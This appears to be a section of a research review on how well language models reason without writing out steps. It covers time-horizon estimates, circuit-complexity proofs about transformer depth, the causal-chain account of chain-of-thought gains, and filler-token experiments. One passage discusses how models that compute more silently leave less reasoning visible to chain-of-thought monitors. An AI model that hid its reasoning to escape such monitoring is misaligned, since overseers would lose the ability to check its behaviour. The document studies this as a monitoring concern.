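Two-hop questions and two-digit sums are tiny problems. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated how large a mathematics problem a leading model can solve immediately. He borrowed a method from METR, an organization that measures AI abilities by how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete. The method fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

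*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person would need, and *b* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The remaining number, *h*, is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time.

Greenblatt tested models on easy mathematics problems without allowing any chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, meaning it could solve about half of the problems that take a person that long. Time horizons without chain of thought had been doubling every nine months. Repeating the problem in the prompt raised performance substantially, and filler tokens, such as a row of numbers before the answer, could also help.

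The main weakness is that the human solving times were estimated by Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking turned on, rather than measured. It estimated how long each problem would take the median AIME participant. Greenblatt thought the estimates looked roughly reasonable but would have preferred real measurements. If every estimate were twice as long as it should be, the true horizon would be 1.75 minutes, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that grew with difficulty could distort both. Claude may also have overestimated the time for problems it found hard, which would make its results fit the curve better than they should.

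Even accurate times would not show how many latent reasoning steps the model took. People spend part of those 3.5 minutes writing things down and checking them. A network can also do in parallel some of what a person does one step at a time, as it did with 36 + 59.

### Better pretraining, better immediate answers

The growth in time horizons raises the question of what is behind it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, identifies two causes. One is better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure how well it has learned by its perplexity on text it has not seen before:

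perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that lower perplexity in the base model improves its ability to reason without a chain of thought. Some changes to the network's architecture also improve this ability.

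OpenAI studied this because it checks for harmful behavior partly by reading its models' chains of thought. A model that can work out more without writing needs to put less of its reasoning where a monitor can see it. Such a model might still write everything down, so OpenAI treats this ability as an imperfect indicator. But it still expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought, based on this indicator and its finding that some kinds of training give models more control over what they write there.

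If pretraining is an important cause of latent reasoning, such reasoning may have grown quite suddenly in OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the perplexities OpenAI published barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Perplexity then improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and an internal model does better still. So better pretraining can explain little of any growth in latent reasoning at OpenAI before GPT-5.3, but perhaps much of any growth since. The pattern is uncertain because OpenAI measured perplexity on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of the measurement.

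*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, by the LessWrong contributor draganover (2026), also found a strong correlation between base models' perplexity and what the finished models can do without a chain of thought. The correlation doesn't prove that better prediction itself produces this ability, because larger networks usually have lower perplexity and often have more layers, which would give them more room to use one result to find another.

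Among the newest models, OpenAI's internal model has a time horizon of roughly 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50, according to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a tongue-in-cheek, AI-written summary of draganover's post. The summary also reports that GPT-6 Astra, which is said to run text through some of its layers repeatedly, did far better without a chain of thought than the trend for earlier models would predict.

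These numbers are second-hand and from a weak source, but they can be compared with Greenblatt's trend. Doubling every nine months from 3.5 minutes would give about nine minutes by the end of 2026, well below even the bottom of the reported range. Models' ability to answer immediately may therefore be growing faster than in 2025, although the two estimates could also differ because they use different problems or different human solving times.

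Even at the slower rate, by about the end of 2028 models would be able to answer half of the mathematics problems that take people an hour without writing steps. Whether a problem requires written steps thus depends on the model as well as the problem. The word problems that GPT-3 could seldom solve without steps take a person a minute or two, and current models can probably solve many of them in a single forward pass. They may still write out the steps, even when they don't need them to get the answer.

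## Why can written steps reach answers that an immediate reply cannot?

A model that answers immediately can fail because the problem takes more sequential operations than the network's layers can carry out. It can also fail when it has learned every fact the answer depends on, but never in the same text, so nothing it learned links the question directly to the answer. Written steps can get around both problems. Researchers have proved a version of each explanation, and the two apply to different cases.

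### Tracking five cups

Five cups stand in a row, and someone swaps two of them at a time. The task is to give the final order.

| Swap | Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | red, blue, green, yellow, white |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | blue, red, green, yellow, white |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | blue, white, green, yellow, red |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | blue, white, red, yellow, green |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | red, white, blue, yellow, green |

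A model that writes out this table only has to read the previous row and apply one swap to produce the next, so row 4,000 is no harder than row 4. Each written result goes back in at the first layer, which *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes as resetting the depth to zero. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls the total depth across all steps the "effective depth", which grows with the number of tokens the model writes even though the network stays the same.

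A model that answers immediately has only one pass through its layers to work out the answer. If each layer applied one swap, a 32-layer network could handle 32 swaps, but combining swaps in pairs is faster. Swaps 1 and 2 together move the cup in position 1 to position 5, the one in position 2 to position 1, and the one in position 5 to position 2, whatever the cups' colors. A network can work this out while it combines swaps 3 and 4, and then combine the two results. This method takes two rounds for four swaps and ten for 1,024.

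The depth grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps, which is why 1,024 swaps take ten rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can solve problems of this kind with that much depth. Still, a long enough series of swaps would need more layers than any fixed number.

With four cups or fewer, some methods need only a fixed number of rounds. For example, even and odd numbers of swaps produce different halves of the possible orders, so checking whether the count is even or odd rules out half the answers. A fixed series of similar shortcuts determines the whole order. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) explains that such shortcuts exist for rearrangements of four objects, but that the construction does not work for five. Most theorists believe that no other method with a fixed number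 of rounds works for five either.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Theorists make this precise by comparing networks with circuits. A circuit consists of gates, each of which takes in ones and zeros and outputs a single one or zero. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is roughly how long the circuit takes to run if gates work in parallel whenever they can. Theorists group problems into classes by the circuits or computers that can solve them.

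The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed however long the input is. Each gate can have any number of inputs and can take a majority vote among them. The number of gates can grow at most polynomially with the input length *n*, for example as *n*² or *n*³. Multiplying two long numbers and adding up a long list of numbers are both in TC⁰.

In NC¹, each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of *n*, so doubling the length of the input adds only a fixed number of levels. The five-cup problem is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, because a fixed-depth method for it would yield one for every other problem in the class. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that it is just as hard to follow a chess game from notation that gives only the starting and ending square of each move.

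P is much broader. It contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, even if each step depends on the result of the previous one.

TC⁰ lies inside NC¹, which lies inside P. Nearly all theorists think these classes are different, but nobody has proved it. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists even whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question. Most of the limits below therefore depend on a very plausible but unproved assumption.

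A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length *n*. This is because a circuit can do the arithmetic of one layer in a fixed number of levels, so a circuit of fixed depth can do the arithmetic of a fixed number of layers.

Feng and colleagues applied this to two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They kept the set of numbers finite by using arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number, as a clock does at 12. They proved that if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth can immediately answer problems of every size unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the problem size.

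The obstacle is the number of steps that must be done in order, rather than the total amount of arithmetic. Adding a thousand numbers takes 999 additions, but a network can do many of them at the same time. In an expression with nested brackets, one operation often can't be done until the result of another is known.

Feng and colleagues then proved that a small network is enough if it writes out its working. It simplifies the expression one operation at a time, as in (7 − 2) × (1 + 3), then 5 × (1 + 3), then 5 × 4, then 20. A network of fixed width needs only five layers to do this for expressions of any length, and four to solve the equations. When the researchers trained small transformers on these and two other tasks, immediate answers were mostly less than 60% accurate. Networks trained on enough worked solutions learned to write out whole solutions, and also did well on problems longer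 than those they had trained on.

### How many steps are enough?

How many steps a model writes matters as much as whether it writes any. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what more a transformer can compute as the number of tokens it may write grows with the input length *n*. The table combines their results with those of Li and colleagues.

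| Tokens written before the answer | Example for *n* = 1,000 | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Linear | About 1,000 | Also five cups, and anything else that takes one pass through the input with a fixed number of possible states |
| Polynomial | 1,000,000 (*n*²) | Exactly the problems in P |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little because a short chain has few possible versions. Ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 form only 1,024 different chains. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one whose tokens all match what the network would have written. This takes many more gates but only a little more depth, so any problem solved this way was already in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal, whose limit for this case was slightly looser, could not name any reasoning problem that so few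 steps would help with.

If the number of written steps grows linearly with the number of swaps, the network can write down the order of the cups after each swap. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so the number of states stays the same however many swaps there are.

For longer chains, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each token the network writes records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the next symbol the machine reads, the network adds up all the earlier moves to get the current position, finds the machine's last visit there, and retrieves what it wrote. Simulating *t* steps therefore takes about *t* tokens. Li and colleagues proved something similar for circuits, with one token for the output of each gate.

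The proofs idealize the network. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that each layer draws only on earlier tokens, not the current one, and gives equal weight to all the tokens it uses. They also let each layer select part of its input before rescaling it, and let the precision of the network's numbers grow slowly with the length of the text. Li and colleagues keep the precision fixed, as it is in real hardware, but allow a different network for each length of input. These idealizations matter mainly for proving what steps can achieve, since Merrill and Sabharwal's upper limits hold without the special assumptions about the layers. In practice, Merrill and Sabharwal think a polynomial number of steps probably requires too much computation for a large model.

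Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, quantify limited depth in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps, such as a chain of thought. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) points out that this depth is proportional to the number of layers in a standard transformer. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates an upper bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, an open model from Google, with 256,000 tokens of text. Even one layer involves many small operations in a row, so this figure is not a count of reasoning steps.

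### Why filler tokens are different

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots before the answer, let a network do more computation but don't add depth. The dots are the same for every question, so they carry no result back to the first layer, and the network can process them all at once, along with the question.

Extra tokens can still help, even if they are only dots. Suppose the prompt lists the roads between 20 towns, and the question is whether any three towns all have direct roads to one another. There are 1,140 sets of three. With one dot for each set, a trained network could check all the sets in parallel, one at each dot, and then see whether any check succeeded. Without the dots, it would have to fit all those checks into the computation at the question's tokens.

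Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) used a similar approach in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* to determine what filler tokens can do. Their proof uses one filler token for each combination of positions in the input. It shows that a fixed-depth transformer with a polynomial number of these tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), such results hold for many network designs but depend heavily on precision and depth.

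*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) reaches a similar result for networks with fixed precision. These networks can solve all the problems in AC⁰ with filler tokens, but only some of them without. AC⁰ is a smaller class than TC⁰ because its circuits have no majority gates. The paper also proves, without relying on any unproved assumption, that for any number of layers, a deeper network can solve some problems that the shallower one cannot, even when the shallower one has a polynomial number of filler tokens. In a small experiment, two-layer networks learned to tell whether a string had an even or odd number of ones when they had filler tokens, but apparently could not learn it without them.

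If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, dots can help with the towns problem, but dots alone cannot solve the five-cups problem at every length. Li and colleagues suggest that this explains why a row of dots did not help LaMDA with word problems. But without training in how to use dots, LaMDA would probably have failed on the towns problem too.

### What the proofs leave open

A proof that a network can solve a problem shows that suitable weights exist, but training still has to find them. If a problem is proven to be beyond a network, the network must fail on some inputs once they are long enough, but it might still be right on nearly all inputs, or on every input short enough to fit in a real prompt. For example, a 32-layer network that combined swaps in pairs, with one round per layer, could in theory track five cups through about four billion swaps.

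Small networks trained for the task behave roughly as the theory predicts. Li and colleagues trained transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing one of five numbers, but with them even shallow networks did well. To test whether the steps helped only by giving the network more to learn from, the researchers also trained networks to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back. These did better than networks trained on the answer alone, but on problems that are hard to do in parallel, the networks that wrote steps did better still, especially when they had few layers. This is good evidence that reading the results back is what matters.

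Models can also learn the faster method through training. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow rearrangements without writing steps, then used activation patching to find out how the models did it. Some models combined neighboring rearrangements in rounds. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, then combined the rest in rounds. The researchers found no sign that any model applied the rearrangements one by one. Which method a model learned depended largely on chance.

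Models without this special training do far worse than their depth would allow. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) gave 25 open models problems with four boxes and between two and 24 swaps. Twelve of the models could do the task reasonably well in writing. When these 12 had to answer immediately, they got the final order right an average of 4.1% of the time on problems with four or more swaps, about the same as guessing (4.2%). The best of them, Qwen3-14B, solved 58% of two-swap problems when it answered immediately and 99.7% of 24-swap problems when it wrote out each step.

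Lack of depth cannot explain these failures. Four boxes are few enough for a fixed-depth shortcut, and even a network that applied one swap at a time would need only four rounds for four swaps. More likely, the models never learned a method for tracking swaps in their layers, because predicting ordinary text rarely requires one. Larger models may do better. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), older and smaller models became much less accurate after two updates, while GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B kept an acceptable accuracy over more updates, particularly with written steps.

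It is still unclear when training leads to a good method. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) leaves open when training favors shortcuts over combining step by step or in rounds. For written steps, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that rewarding only correct final answers can teach a transformer to reason in steps, but only with the right training data.

The theorems on depth therefore show that some problems will eventually require written steps, but they don't explain every gain from writing steps. The word problems that Wei and colleagues used in 2022 take only a handful of operations each, so the shortage of layers described by the theorems is probably not the whole reason PaLM's score tripled when it wrote out the steps.

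### Joining facts learned separately

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) offers the other explanation, arguing that steps help when training text covers closely related things together and more distant ones apart. In the paper's example, a page about France names its capital, and a page about Paris describes its climate, but few pages about France describe the capital's climate. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use what it learned from pages about Paris.

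The argument is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose that after heavy rain (*A*), a river is high (*B*) 90% of the time. The ferry is canceled (*C*) on 80% of the days when the river is high and 20% of the days when it isn't. Weather reports mention the rain and the river, and notices at the dock mention the river and the ferry, but no text mentions the rain and the ferry together. If the rain affects the ferry only through the river, the chance of a cancellation after heavy rain is

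P(*C*|*A*) = P(*B*|*A*) × P(*C*|*B*) + P(not *B*|*A*) × P(*C*|not *B*)

= 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

A learner that has never seen *A* and *C* together has no direct estimate of this number, so it would naturally fall back on the overall rate of cancellations. If the river is high on 30% of all days, that rate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, about half the correct figure.

A model that writes steps puts the chance of a cancellation at 74% only on average across its responses. In nine responses out of ten, it writes that the river is high and then puts the chance at 80%. In the rest, it writes that the river is not high and then puts the chance at 20%.

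This is the most precise version of the idea that reasoning in sequence exposes patterns that a single prompt misses. The model never learned the connection between the rain and the ferry, but the connection follows from what it did learn. Once the text states the condition of the river, the model can apply what it learned about rivers and ferries. The steps therefore derive a new answer from two stored pieces of knowledge rather than uncovering a stored answer.

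Prystawski and colleagues proved that this advantage exists for chains of any length when the learner's data show only neighboring variables together. Their ideal learner balances matching its data against staying close to a uniform guess. Its estimates for neighbors fall somewhere between the true probability and that guess. For variables that never appear together in its data, its estimate is just the guess, which is 50% for a yes-or-no question. If each estimate about the river and the ferry moves a tenth of the way toward 50%, the 90% becomes 86%, the 80% becomes 77% and the 20% becomes 23%. Going through the river then gives 0.86 × 0.77 + 0.14 × 0.23, or about 0.69. That is much closer to 0.74 than the direct guess of 0.5, even though the estimate for every link is slightly wrong.

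They then tested the idea on ten-layer transformers. The training data came from artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others, and each sample showed only a small neighborhood of related variables. The researchers kept certain pairs of variables from ever appearing together, then had the network predict one from the other. Its predictions were much better when it first generated other variables, and they were about as good when the network selected those variables as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones.

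Writing out irrelevant variables as steps did not help, so the benefit did not come from extra tokens alone. Steps also helped little when the training samples showed nearly all the variables at once, or grouped variables that had little influence on each other. For pairs that had appeared together in training, immediate predictions were already almost perfect.

Learning from small neighborhoods and then reasoning in steps also took less training data. It needed about 200 million tokens to reach an accuracy that immediate prediction reached only after about 650 million, even though the networks that predicted immediately had seen all the variables together, including the test pairs. However, individual chains were unreliable. With only one or two chains per question, predictions were worse than immediate ones, and the researchers averaged ten to get their main results.

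When a trained network could not infer a relationship, it tended to give the overall rate, as in the ferry example, rather than the uniform guess in the theorem. Prystawski and colleagues say their theory does not explain this. Their worlds are also far simpler than language, and they consider their results more relevant to models that write steps without examples than to models with worked solutions to imitate.

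The two explanations predict different effects of training. If a model lacks the depth for a problem, more examples of questions with immediate answers won't make it reliable on problems of every length. But if it has only seen the pieces separately, training on them together should let it answer immediately. The two-hop results of Balesni and colleagues fit the second explanation, since models could combine two invented facts without written steps when both appeared in the same training document.

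The model also needs the right pieces of information to combine. If heavy rain sometimes floods the road to the dock as well, the cancellation rate after rain will be above 74%, and a chain that mentions only the river will underestimate it, however carefully the model reasons.

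## How much of the gain comes from extra computation alone?

When a model working on the apple problem writes "23 − 20 = 3", the new text can help its later passes in three ways. Each token gives the network another position to compute in, and later tokens can use the results. The written 3 also re-enters the network at the first layer, so the next operation can start from a finished result. Finally, the text can guide the model by stating a useful fact or setting out a method.

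Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, give a model extra positions for computation without any written reasoning. If they raise the model's score, some of the gain from written reasoning steps may come from the extra computation.

### Teaching networks to use filler

In 2022, writing dots before answering didn't improve LaMDA's performance. In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, Sachan (2023) had models write irrelevant text such as "a b c d e" before they solved a problem. This didn't help GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, and Tamera Lanham had found the same in similar experiments on Claude.

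These models had probably never learned to use meaningless text. In *Think Before You Speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) therefore trained a one-billion-parameter model with a special pause token from the start. During pretraining, they inserted pauses at random until a tenth of the text was pauses. They then trained the model separately on each of nine tasks, with 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer.

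The model outperformed one trained without pauses on eight of the nine tasks. The largest gain, 18 points, was on SQuAD, where a model has to find a question's answer in a passage. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. When the pauses appeared only in the final training for each task, the gains were smaller and less consistent, and accuracy on GSM8K fell. Adding periods to the prompts of the model trained without pauses brought no gain.

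Sprague and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern for written steps, which helped greatly on GSM8K and hardly at all on reading comprehension. The comparison is loose, because the pause-trained model was very small and could barely solve the word problems, but it suggests that extra positions and written steps help with different things. Goyal and colleagues speculate that pauses let the network spread its attention more finely over a passage.

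In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) designed a problem that filler dots could help a network solve. The network is given a list of numbers, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, and has to decide whether any three of them have digits that add up, in each column, to a number ending in zero. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. The network can add all the pairs at the same time, one per dot, and then look for a third number that completes any of them.

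A four-layer network trained on ten million examples with dots was right every time on lists of 12 three-digit numbers. A network trained five times as long without dots was right 66% of the time, close to guessing. On lists of six numbers, both networks learned the task.

The network could not learn this method from dots alone. In half of its training examples, the sum of every pair was written out, which demonstrated a method whose parts can run at the same time. When every example contained only dots, accuracy on lists of 14 numbers stayed at about 71%, the same as without dots. Pfau and colleagues also tried written examples in which each result determined what to check next, as often happens when people show their working. After training with these examples, the network failed to make use of dots in eight of nine runs.

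On an easier task about pairs of numbers, the best network got 78.7% right when it answered immediately, 93.6% with filler that repeated the input, and 95.1% with written steps. Filler produced 91% of the gain from written steps (14.9 of 16.4 points). Extra positions can therefore provide nearly all the benefit of written steps, at least when the task splits into independent parts and the network is trained on examples of how to split it. Pfau and colleagues thought that existing language models were unlikely to benefit from filler, partly because the reasoning in ordinary text is rarely parallel.

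### Newer models benefit without special training

By the end of 2025, several leading models benefited from filler tokens. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tested models on 907 fairly easy competition problems, most of them from a middle-school contest. One asks how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The prompt gave ten examples with immediate answers and told the model to reply with only a number. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of the problems this way. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after each problem raised its score to 51.0%.

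A prompt's wording can affect a model's score apart from any extra computation, so Greenblatt varied it. With the filler numbers in place, Opus 4.5 scored 50.4% when they were left unexplained and 51.1% when they were labeled distractors. When the prompt mentioned filler but contained none, the score was 45.8%, about the same as in the original test without filler. Dots and dummy Latin text worked roughly as well as numbers. This is good evidence that the gain came from the tokens rather than the instructions.

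Repeating the problem so that it appeared five times gave 51.2%. This is a less clean test because repetition does more than add positions. A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the network processes the beginning of the first copy without any information about the end, but from the second copy on it can use the whole problem.

Some models gained nothing from filler. GPT-4o scored 19.2% without it and 18.4% with it, and GPT-5.1 went from 20.9% to 20.4%. On a second set of problems, which consisted of arithmetic expressions, filler raised Opus 4.5 from 46.8% to 58.7% but lowered Gemini 3 Pro from 53.2% to 31.8%. Repeating the problem, however, raised Gemini's score to 68.3%. The competition problems also involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt notes that filler may not help with anything else.

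Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, tested filler tokens on open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest gained the most, up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions, while the larger ones gained little or nothing. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy fell to 20–30% in almost every case, about what guessing among four options would achieve.

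Jang and colleagues think that small models benefit most because they have the least capacity. But the weakest models in Greenblatt's study gained almost nothing, and Goyal and colleagues saw gains on fewer tasks with a smaller model. Jang and colleagues' prompts also contained no worked examples, so filler may have changed how the small model handled the format of the questions.

### Thirteen models compared

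*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations and on multiplication of two four-digit numbers. Each prompt included ten examples, and the filler was a count from 1 to 100. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for nine of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
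|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

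Most of the 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 probably comes from how the replies were selected. Models sometimes write out steps despite the instruction to answer immediately, and the researchers discarded those replies. A model is more likely to write steps for a hard problem, so the remaining replies tend to be for easier ones. Opus 4.6 wrote steps about 90% of the time when given filler, so its score of 91.7% covers only about a tenth of the problems.

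Results from Opus 4.5 show how large this selection effect can be. When allowed to write steps on the arithmetic problems, it did so 61% of the time and got 67.4% of the problems it answered without steps right. When the researchers prevented it from writing steps by starting its reply with "Answer:", its score fell to 57–58%. The table uses this stricter method for Opus 4.5, but the companies' interfaces didn't allow it for Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2.

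Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler and found large differences in their effects, so the number of extra positions is not the only thing that matters. When the filler was names of animals or fruits, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication fell from 90.6% to almost zero, because the model wrote at length instead of giving short answers. The best kind of filler for Qwen3-235B depended on whether the prompt contained examples. Opus 4.5 was less sensitive to the kind of filler, and almost every kind helped it.

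The position of the filler mattered too. Repeating the word "pause" after a multiplication problem raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 8.9 points, compared with only 1.6 points when the filler came before the problem. This is what you would expect if the network uses the extra positions to work on the problem, since positions before the problem have no access to it.

But filler can sometimes help even when its positions can't use information from the problem. Qwen3-235B's weights are public, so Baherwani and colleagues could block its filler positions from using anything earlier in the prompt. Without examples, the model got 57.3% of the multiplication problems right with no filler, 60.9% with ordinary filler and 60.7% with blocked filler. In another run, the figures were 41.8%, 47.2% and 48.8%.

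With the block in place, the filler positions did the same computation whatever the two numbers were, so they can't have helped to multiply them. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may have changed how the network distributed its attention, or helped by moving the answer further from the question, so they don't attribute the gains from filler to extra computation alone. However, filler was unreliable in this model, and only Anthropic could run the same test on Opus 4.5.

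Baherwani and colleagues were also unable to train Qwen3-235B to benefit from filler. Reinforcement learning with filler improved its multiplication, but it scored about the same with filler (73.6%) as without (73.2%). Training it on filler and answers written by Opus 4.5 didn't help either, which is unsurprising because whatever Opus computes at the filler positions isn't in the text for another model to copy.

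### Reading the dots

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what happens inside two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, at the filler positions. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" On short systems of equations, it roughly doubled both models' accuracy, from 31.1% to 61.0% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18.4% to 36.4% for Kimi K2. Gains were smaller on questions that add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. DeepSeek V3 rose from 21.1% to 24.1%, and Kimi K2 from 27.3% to 35.6%.

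To read what the network had computed, the researchers saved the list of numbers that each layer held at each filler token. They turned every list into next-token probabilities, as Yang and colleagues had done to detect Stevie Wonder. Some tokens score highly whatever the question is, so the researchers subtracted each token's average score over all questions to find the tokens that were unusually likely for each one. They then summed the scores across the filler positions and the second half of the layers, and ranked the tokens by total.

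When DeepSeek V3 correctly answered a question like the one about Mozart, the hidden fact (35, his age at death) was among the two highest-ranked numbers 84.8% of the time. The main intermediate value in the equations was in the top two 82.1% of the time. When a question involved two facts, both were in the top two 35.2% of the time for DeepSeek V3 and 74.1% for Kimi K2.

The paper's headline success rate of 82–94% is less direct because a Claude model guessed the hidden values from the 50 highest-ranked tokens, without seeing the question. When the researchers replaced the two correct numbers in DeepSeek V3's lists with random ones, Claude still identified both 39.2% of the time, presumably from other tokens in the list, such as the names of elements.

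In questions that required adding two facts, the first fact appeared at the early filler positions and the second at later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both facts were still present but the sum was missing, so the error was in the addition.

A value can be present at the dots without affecting the answer. To test whether the model used the value, Brauer and colleagues paired questions that added the same number to different facts. For example, one question might add 93 to Mozart's age at death (35), giving 128, and the other might add 93 to Beethoven's (56), giving 149.

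They then replaced what the network had stored at the dots in the Mozart run with what it had stored there in the Beethoven run, leaving the question about Mozart in place. If the model were not using the dots, this should not have made 149, the answer to the Beethoven question, more likely. But in tests with 100 dots, the answer to the other question rose from about 96th to about 11th among the possible next tokens, and in 13% of cases it became the model's answer.

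The location of each fact also mattered. In the questions with two facts, the first fact was most often readable at 12 filler positions. Copying only those 12 had 93% of the effect of copying all the filler positions, while copying the other 41 had little effect.

These transplants are the best evidence that models can use filler to work on a question. But the copied fact seldom fully determined the answer, so computation at other positions must also matter. In the equations, the transplant changed the model's answer about 35% of the time but produced the other problem's answer only 6% of the time. More often, it caused a mistake.

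Brauer and colleagues also compared filler with written steps. One of their problems, in shortened form, is to find 3*da* − 79 given that *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21. The solution goes through 102, 81 and 243 to reach 164. When DeepSeek V3 answered such problems immediately, these values appeared at the answer position, the early ones in lower layers and the later ones in higher layers. With 25 filler dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

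So the computation at the dots seems to be a spread-out version of the computation behind an immediate answer, not a silent chain of thought. The evidence is a visual comparison on one task, but it agrees with the theory that filler tokens allow more parallel computation without adding sequential steps.

Dots doubled accuracy even on problems in which each operation needs the result of the last. The network has about 60 layers and the problem above takes four operations, so depth was probably not the limit. The extra computation may have let the network do each operation more reliably. Greenblatt likewise notes that filler can help with very serial problems.

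Filler can also help a model follow a second instruction while it does the main task. Baherwani and colleagues told Opus 4.5 to write "N/A" in place of a product whenever the product was odd. With filler, the model did this for 44.5% of odd products, up from 33.5%, and it multiplied the other pairs as accurately as before. Checking whether a product is odd takes very little computation, since both numbers must be odd. Filler brought no significant gain on two harder rules, one of which applied to products that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

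### What share of the gain does filler account for?

Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 the competition problems with 12,000 tokens for reasoning, and it solved 90.6% of them. This makes it possible to compare the gain from filler with the gain from written reasoning:

(51.0 − 45.2) / (90.6 − 45.2) = 5.8 / 45.4 ≈ 13%

Filler therefore recovers about 6 of the 45 points, or 13%. This covers only what the model gained from more parallel computation. When a model writes down a result and then uses it, it also does extra serial computation, which dots can't provide. The experiment doesn't show how much of the other 87% comes from reusing results in this way and how much from helpful content, such as a reminder of the right formula.

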